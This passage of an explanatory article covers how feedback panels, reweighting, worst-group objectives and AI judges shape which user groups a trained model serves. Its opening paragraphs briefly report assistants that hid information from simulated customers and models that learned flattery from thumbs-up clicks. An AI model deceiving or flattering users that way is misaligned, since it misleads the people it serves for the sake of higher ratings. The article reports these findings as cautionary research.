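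The researchers then showed the simulated customers the likely outcome of their decision before asking for a rating. This made the assistants more truthful and raised the value of the purchases above zero. Human participants also got better results from assistants trained this way and were more satisfied with them. A more representative panel would not have solved the original problem, because no customer could see what the assistant was hiding.

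*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on training chatbots already in use, reports further distortions in real user feedback. Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model trained to predict their clicks favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries, which rewarded flattery. The developers concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, but kept them as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

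#### Users who choose different assistants

Users also choose which assistant to use. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which American Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Törnberg and colleagues then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with a 90% Democratic audience for one model in each pair and a 90% Republican audience for the other.

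On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the paired models chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of these differences could be random, but in all 15 runs each model's answers leaned, on average, towards its own audience. The 90–10 split was chosen to make the test strong and doesn't estimate how divided real audiences are. Weaker training produced much smaller differences.

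A further experiment with a smaller Qwen model shows why more feedback doesn't correct bias. When the number of simulated users answering each question rose from 10 to 50 and each audience's political mix stayed the same, the share of questions on which the two models differed rose from 20.6% to 32.9%, because each model learned its own audience's views more thoroughly. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

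### Quotas, weights and wider panels

Quotas ensure that a panel includes set numbers of people with particular traits. A random panel of 40 has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. A proportional quota removes that risk but guarantees only two members of the group. If those two people make 1,000 comparisons each, with the same correlation as before, their comparisons give about as much information as 39 comparisons made by 39 different people.

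Quotas also cover only the traits the developer thought of. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) describes an Anthropic model whose feedback came mainly from North Americans who roughly matched the American census. That panel leaves out most of the world, though it might be reasonable for one country. Quotas can be hard to fill, too. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance of ages and political views, but only 19% of their participants were conservative and 4% were over 60.

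*Reweighting* corrects the balance after the developer has collected the data. Each comparison is weighted by its group's share of stakeholders divided by that group's share of the panel. If the minority in the running example is 20% of stakeholders but only two people in a panel of 40, each minority comparison gets a weight of 4 and each majority comparison gets about 0.84. Pooled training on the weighted data should give the same result as a representative panel, with A chosen over C 64% of the time.

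The correction makes the estimate less precise. The usual approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would be as informative is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which gives about 27 for this panel of 40. Reweighting also assumes that the two minority members on the panel resemble those who aren't on it. If older crowdworkers are unusually comfortable with technology, giving them more weight amplifies the views of unusual older people. In the flattery example, a developer could in principle weight each click by how rarely that kind of user clicks, but would need to know the kinds and their click rates.

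A developer should also correct the balance of opinions before the first stage of training that uses them, because adding balanced comparisons later may not be enough. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a partisan lean by supervised fine-tuning, then tried to remove it. A second round of fine-tuning could restore balance from every starting point, using a mixture of answers that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it started, and correcting an extreme lean took a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. When the training included GRPO, some leans remained whatever the mixture.

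Another option is to mix in feedback from a wider population. When Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population, the share of questions on which the two models differed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. This agreement doesn't mean that either model served both parties well.

The most reliable way to reduce chance error is to ask more people fewer questions each. The table shows the effect of dividing 40,000 comparisons among panels of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.05 and people picked at random.

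| People | Comparisons each | Chance of missing a 5% group | Chance of missing a 1% group | Equivalent comparisons by separate people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 13% | 67% | 785 |
| 400 | 100 | almost none | 2% | 6,723 |
| 4,000 | 10 | almost none | almost none | 27,586 |
| 40,000 | 1 | almost none | almost none | 40,000 |

Most of the benefit comes before the last row. A developer who goes that far and collects only one comparison from each person can't check whether people are consistent or infer groups from their choices. Between 10 and 100 comparisons per person is a sensible range, and Community Alignment has about 65. Large panels need not be expensive. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total.

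### Why no objective can recover an absent group

Suppose everyone on the panel in the running example belongs to the majority. The missing 20% might have the utilities used so far (0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C) or, equally, the reverse (1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C). The panel's answers would be the same in both cases, and so would the trained model, because the training method uses only those answers.

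For each response, the missing group's two possible utilities add up to 1, so its expected utilities in the two cases also add up to 1, whatever mixture of responses the model gives. In at least one case, the group therefore gets at most 0.5, although a developer who knew its preferences could have given it 1. This holds for any objective, any algorithm and any number of comparisons.

Worst-group training has the same problem, because it protects only the worst-served group *in the data*. If the data contain only the majority, it becomes ordinary training for the majority, and a missing group with its original utilities drops from 0.38 to 0.18, as in the earlier majority-only example. Nash training also favours A. A minimal-change design with a floor of 0.5 for the majority would leave the reference model unchanged, because it already meets that floor, and the missing group would keep its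 0.38. But we can't learn what that group wants by staying close to the reference model.

A developer could add an imaginary group to the worst-group objective, but would have to guess its preferences. A language model might guess better, since *Emulate or Estimate?* found that post-trained models are fairly good at describing how opinion is distributed. But when Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer as members of particular groups, the answers matched those groups' opinions only modestly better, and the gaps between groups remained. The guesses are also likely to be worst for people who appear little in the pretraining text, who may be the same people the panel missed.

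Recruiting a few members of a group makes it possible to learn what the group wants, but a few may not be enough to learn it accurately. In the film-review experiment of Mukherjee and colleagues, a group had to supply about 20% of the comparisons. If the same is true elsewhere, a developer may have to recruit a group that makes up 5% of the population at several times its share. If the objective depends on group size, the developer would then weight the comparisons to restore the balance.

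## Testing whom the trained model serves

Even after recruiting every group and choosing an objective, a developer can't assume that each group will end up better off, because training relies on estimated rewards that may be wrong. The developer can check this directly by asking people from each group who took no part in the training.

1. Before training, write down the groups, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter.
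2. Recruit new people from each group, and use prompts that did not appear in training.
3. Have them compare the trained model with both the reference model and a model trained on pooled feedback, in random order and without knowing which is which.
4. Report every group's result and margin of error, as well as the average.

The first step matters because different measures can favour different models, and a developer who chooses the measure after testing can usually find one that favours the new model. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people compared four models blind. In 72% of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time.

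The same experiment shows why both comparisons in the third step are needed. People chose the first response of a model personalised to their own past feedback 32% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback and 22% for the original model. Most of the gain over the original model therefore came from training on varied feedback rather than from personalisation. Every extra 100 characters also multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a tester should report how long each model's answers are.

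An average bias score can hide biases in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models preferred text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion but favoured text that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. These biases cancelled out, so the overall score was near zero.

### Margins of error

If a group truly prefers the trained model with probability p, the 95% margin of error on n independent comparisons is about

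1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a win rate of 50%, this is 14 points either way for 50 prompts and 5 points for 400. The worst-group result is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. In the table's example, a developer tests ten groups that all have a true win rate of 50%.

| Comparisons per group | Margin for one group | Lowest of ten groups, typically | Margin that covers all ten at once |
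|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 39% | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 42% | 14 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 46% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 48% | 4 points |

With 50 prompts, a developer would typically find a "worst-served" group at 39% and a "best-served" group at 61%, even if the model serves all ten groups identically. To avoid being misled, the developer can test the apparent worst group again on new people or use the wider margins in the last column.

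These figures also assume that every comparison is independent. If 40 people make ten comparisons each, and each person's answers have the correlation of 0.05 used in the last section, the 400 answers give about as much information as 276 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 5 points to 6. Reusing a few prompts has a similar effect, because a hundred people judging responses to the same 50 prompts can't show how the model would do on others.

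#### Rereading published gains

The difference between two win rates, each measured on 50 prompts, has a margin of error of about 20 points if the results are independent. For the worse-served group in each pair, MaxMin-RLHF scored 8.5 to 12.4 points higher than ten-to-one pooling, which is well within that margin. The average advantage over the three pairs is 10.5 points, with a margin of about 11, so the advantage is plausible but not established. The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF improved on its starting model is slightly stronger. No single group's result is conclusive, but the average win rate over all six groups is 57%, with a margin of 6 points.

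Gopinadh and colleagues held out a quarter of their 60 simulated raters, which leaves roughly 240 test comparisons, or 80 per group. The 21-point rise in overall accuracy is far too large to be chance. The measured gap between groups also narrowed, from 15.9 points to 9.6, but the experiment is too small to determine how much the method narrowed it. With 80 comparisons each, three groups that a model predicted equally well would typically differ by about 9 points from highest to lowest, so the remaining gap may be entirely due to chance.

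The coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues is more convincing. They fixed the groups before running the experiment and compared the methods on the same splits of the data, which removes much of the shared noise. Their method's worst-group distortion was 0.20 lower than Nash training's, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. Taking the worst group within each run still tends to inflate every method's figure, so the difference between the two methods is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

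### What each measure captures

The table applies five measures to two policies from the running example, pooled training and worst-group training, both with a KL coefficient of 0.5.

| Measure | Pooled, majority | Pooled, minority | Worst-group, majority | Worst-group, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 53% | 47% | 46% | 54% |
| Mean reward | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
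| Shortfall from the group's own best policy | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Largest average advantage of any rival | 8 points | 35 points | 21 points | 21 points |
| Fairness index (both groups together) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Win rate* is the easiest measure to collect, but it can make a large loss look small. Pooled training cuts the minority's utility by about a third, from 0.38 to 0.26, yet the minority prefers the trained model's response 47% of the time, because people's choices are noisy and the two models often give the same response. Distinguishing 47% from 50% takes more than 1,000 comparisons.

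*Mean reward* shows the loss clearly if the scores are right. But the scores come from a reward model, and a developer who tests with the same reward model used in training will count over-optimisation as improvement. The scores also have no natural zero or scale across groups.

*Shortfall*, called regret earlier, removes the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards but not their arbitrary scale. Calculating it requires training a separate model for each group, and its value depends on how far those models may move from the reference model. It also changes which groups appear badly off. Under worst-group training, the two groups get equal rewards, but the majority's shortfall is more than twice the minority's.

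Brodkey and colleagues call the fourth measure *exploitability*. For each group, the rival is the fixed mixture of responses that the group would most often prefer to the trained model's. Exploitability is the rival's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The minority would choose C over the pooled policy's response 67% of the time and reject it 33% of the time, a gap of 35 points when computed from unrounded figures. The measure needs only comparisons, so no one has to put different groups' utilities on a common scale. It can be negative for a model that adapts to each user, since such a model may beat every fixed mixture. A tester can't try every rival to a real language model and would have to pick some, such as a model trained for each group, so the result would be only a lower limit on exploitability.

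#### A perfect score for bad service

Srewa and colleagues measure fairness with an index based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean:

index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

They calculate the index for each question and average the results. Suppose a model always gives a fourth response, a vague evasion that both groups value at 0.1. The standard deviation is zero, so the index is 1, its maximum. The reference model gives the groups values of 0.71 and 0.38, and its index is 0.92. A developer who chose by this index would replace the reference model with one that is much worse for both groups.

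A milder version of this occurred in Srewa and colleagues' results. When the smallest model ranked survey answers, their method and the strict minimum had the same fairness index, 0.821, but the strict minimum scored lower both on average and for the worst-served group. The index also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to both groups' rewards under pooled training raises the index from 0.78 to 0.97 without changing any responses. A fairness index can therefore mislead unless it is reported with the groups' actual results.

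### Can AI judges stand in for people?

Most experiments in this field used a language model to judge the results, to simulate the annotators, or both. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Srewa and colleagues, a single model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Such tests show that training worked as intended, but not that any group would be pleased with the model.

Whether an AI judge can replace a human one depends heavily on the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) took three people's labels for each item, replaced one with a model's label, and measured how well the three labels agreed before and after. A model passes if the researchers can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested. The figure rose to 47% when each model could use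 its best prompt, but this is generous because every extra prompt is another chance to pass. All the models tested passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

A judge can pass this test without representing minorities. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately within each group when the aim is to represent them all. This requires at least three labels per item from each group, which few datasets have.

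#### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A common shortcut is to tell the judge whom to imitate. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text was with ratings from real groups. Without such an instruction, the models' ratings were closest to those of college-educated annotators, and most models were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones.

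Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator moved their ratings further from those of Black annotators. The effect was largest for offensiveness, where it was equivalent to misplacing another 30% of the probability by one step on the five-point scale. Black annotators rated the texts as more offensive than the average annotator did, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.04. The models were apparently reproducing an expectation about each group. But naming the group made the ratings of versions without instruction tuning more accurate for every group, and it did not make politeness ratings less accurate for any minority group. Each text had only about six ratings, so any one group's opinion of a text is uncertain, though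 averaging over thousands of texts reduces the uncertainty.

Reward models can be skewed in a different direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven of them best matched the survey opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. The seven ranked groups in broadly similar orders (average correlation 0.67), and prompting did not correct the bias. The contrast with Occhipinti and colleagues' judges may be due to different models and tasks. A developer can't know which groups a judge will favour without measuring it.

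#### The case for AI estimates

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than telling it to answer as a woman. They compared its estimate with the views of at least 50 women. One estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers, and more accurate than a single person's guess at what the group would say.

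This helps a developer who could afford only a few labels per item, but it is a low standard. Five yes-or-no answers from an evenly divided group have a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 answers. Asking more people keeps reducing the error, but asking the model again helps only slightly because it tends to repeat the same mistake. The estimates also got worse for narrower and less common groups, and people were better than most models at judging how non-binary people's views of particular comments differed from men's. AI estimates are therefore weakest for the groups that are most important to check in a worst-group test.

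#### Simulated users

*PRISM-X* repeated its human experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile. The simulation's results for the models' overall popularity closely matched the human results, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the experiment compared only four models, and one of the simulation's two versions put the top two in the wrong order.

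| Who picked the participant's favourite model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40% |
| The participant, using a second measure | 69% |

In its own conversations, GPT-4o gave the top rank to the first model shown 45% of the time and to the last 7% of the time, while people showed little such bias. Newer simulators may do better, but a developer would have to check them against real people in the same way.

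An AI judge can also agree well with people about which response is better overall but poorly about whether a response suits a particular group. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared an AI judge with three residents of Singapore on 100 judgements. The judge agreed with the residents about overall quality roughly as well as they agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Its agreement with them was only 0.32 on whether a response suited the persona it was meant to represent. A sensible approach is to use AI judges to narrow down many candidate models and people to make the final comparison within each group.

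### Groups nobody named

A model can serve every named group equally well and still fail people in particular combinations of those groups. Suppose that young women and older men prefer the trained model 70% of the time, while young men and older women prefer it 30% of the time. If the four groups are equally large, the win rate is 50% for women, men, younger people and older people.

Testing every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical. If 400 people make one comparison each and five traits each split them in half, each side of a trait has 200 people and a margin of error of 7 points. The 32 combinations have 12 or 13 people each and margins of about 28 points. A developer can reasonably test single traits and a few combinations chosen in advance, then treat a poor result in any other combination as a reason to recruit more people. Groups need not be demographic. *MixDPO* (2026)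 also breaks results down by whether people were discussing their values, something controversial or any topic they liked.

Another option is to infer groups from the feedback, but the inferred groups may be wrong. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters matched the true groups with a score of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had designed the groups to be distinct. The test can also be circular. For example, sorting testers by whether they liked the new model would produce one group with a 100% win rate and another with 0%, whatever the model was like. To avoid this, the developer should infer the groups from one set of answers and measure how well the model serves them on another.

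Evaluators can look for hidden disagreement without defining any groups. If everyone has a 50% chance of preferring the new model and each person makes 20 independent comparisons, the model's win rate will vary from person to person with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A much wider spread shows that the model suits some people and not others, and interviewing the people with the lowest win rates may reveal what they have in common.

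### What to publish about the panel

Outsiders can check little of this unless the developer describes the panel. *PRISM-X* is a good example. It reports that participants came from the recruitment platform Prolific, earned £12 an hour and spent 52 minutes on average, and it acknowledges the skew in the original sample. It also reports that only 530 of the original 1,500 participants returned after two years. Readers need both numbers to consider whether those who returned are unusually interested in AI.

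A developer should also publish:

- the instructions and any screening test;
- the number of people and comparisons in each group, for training and testing separately;
- how the developer combined conflicting answers, including any weights or floors;
- every group's result with its margin of error, and which groups the developer chose before seeing the data;
- the name, version and prompt of any AI judge, and its agreement with people from each group.

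Where possible, the comparisons should include anonymous identifiers for the people who made them, which many existing datasets lack. A detailed profile can identify someone even without a name, particularly in a small group, so the developer may have to publish only broad categories or let outside researchers analyse the full data under supervision. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason not to publish, since a table of group sizes and win rates reveals almost nothing about how the company trained its model.
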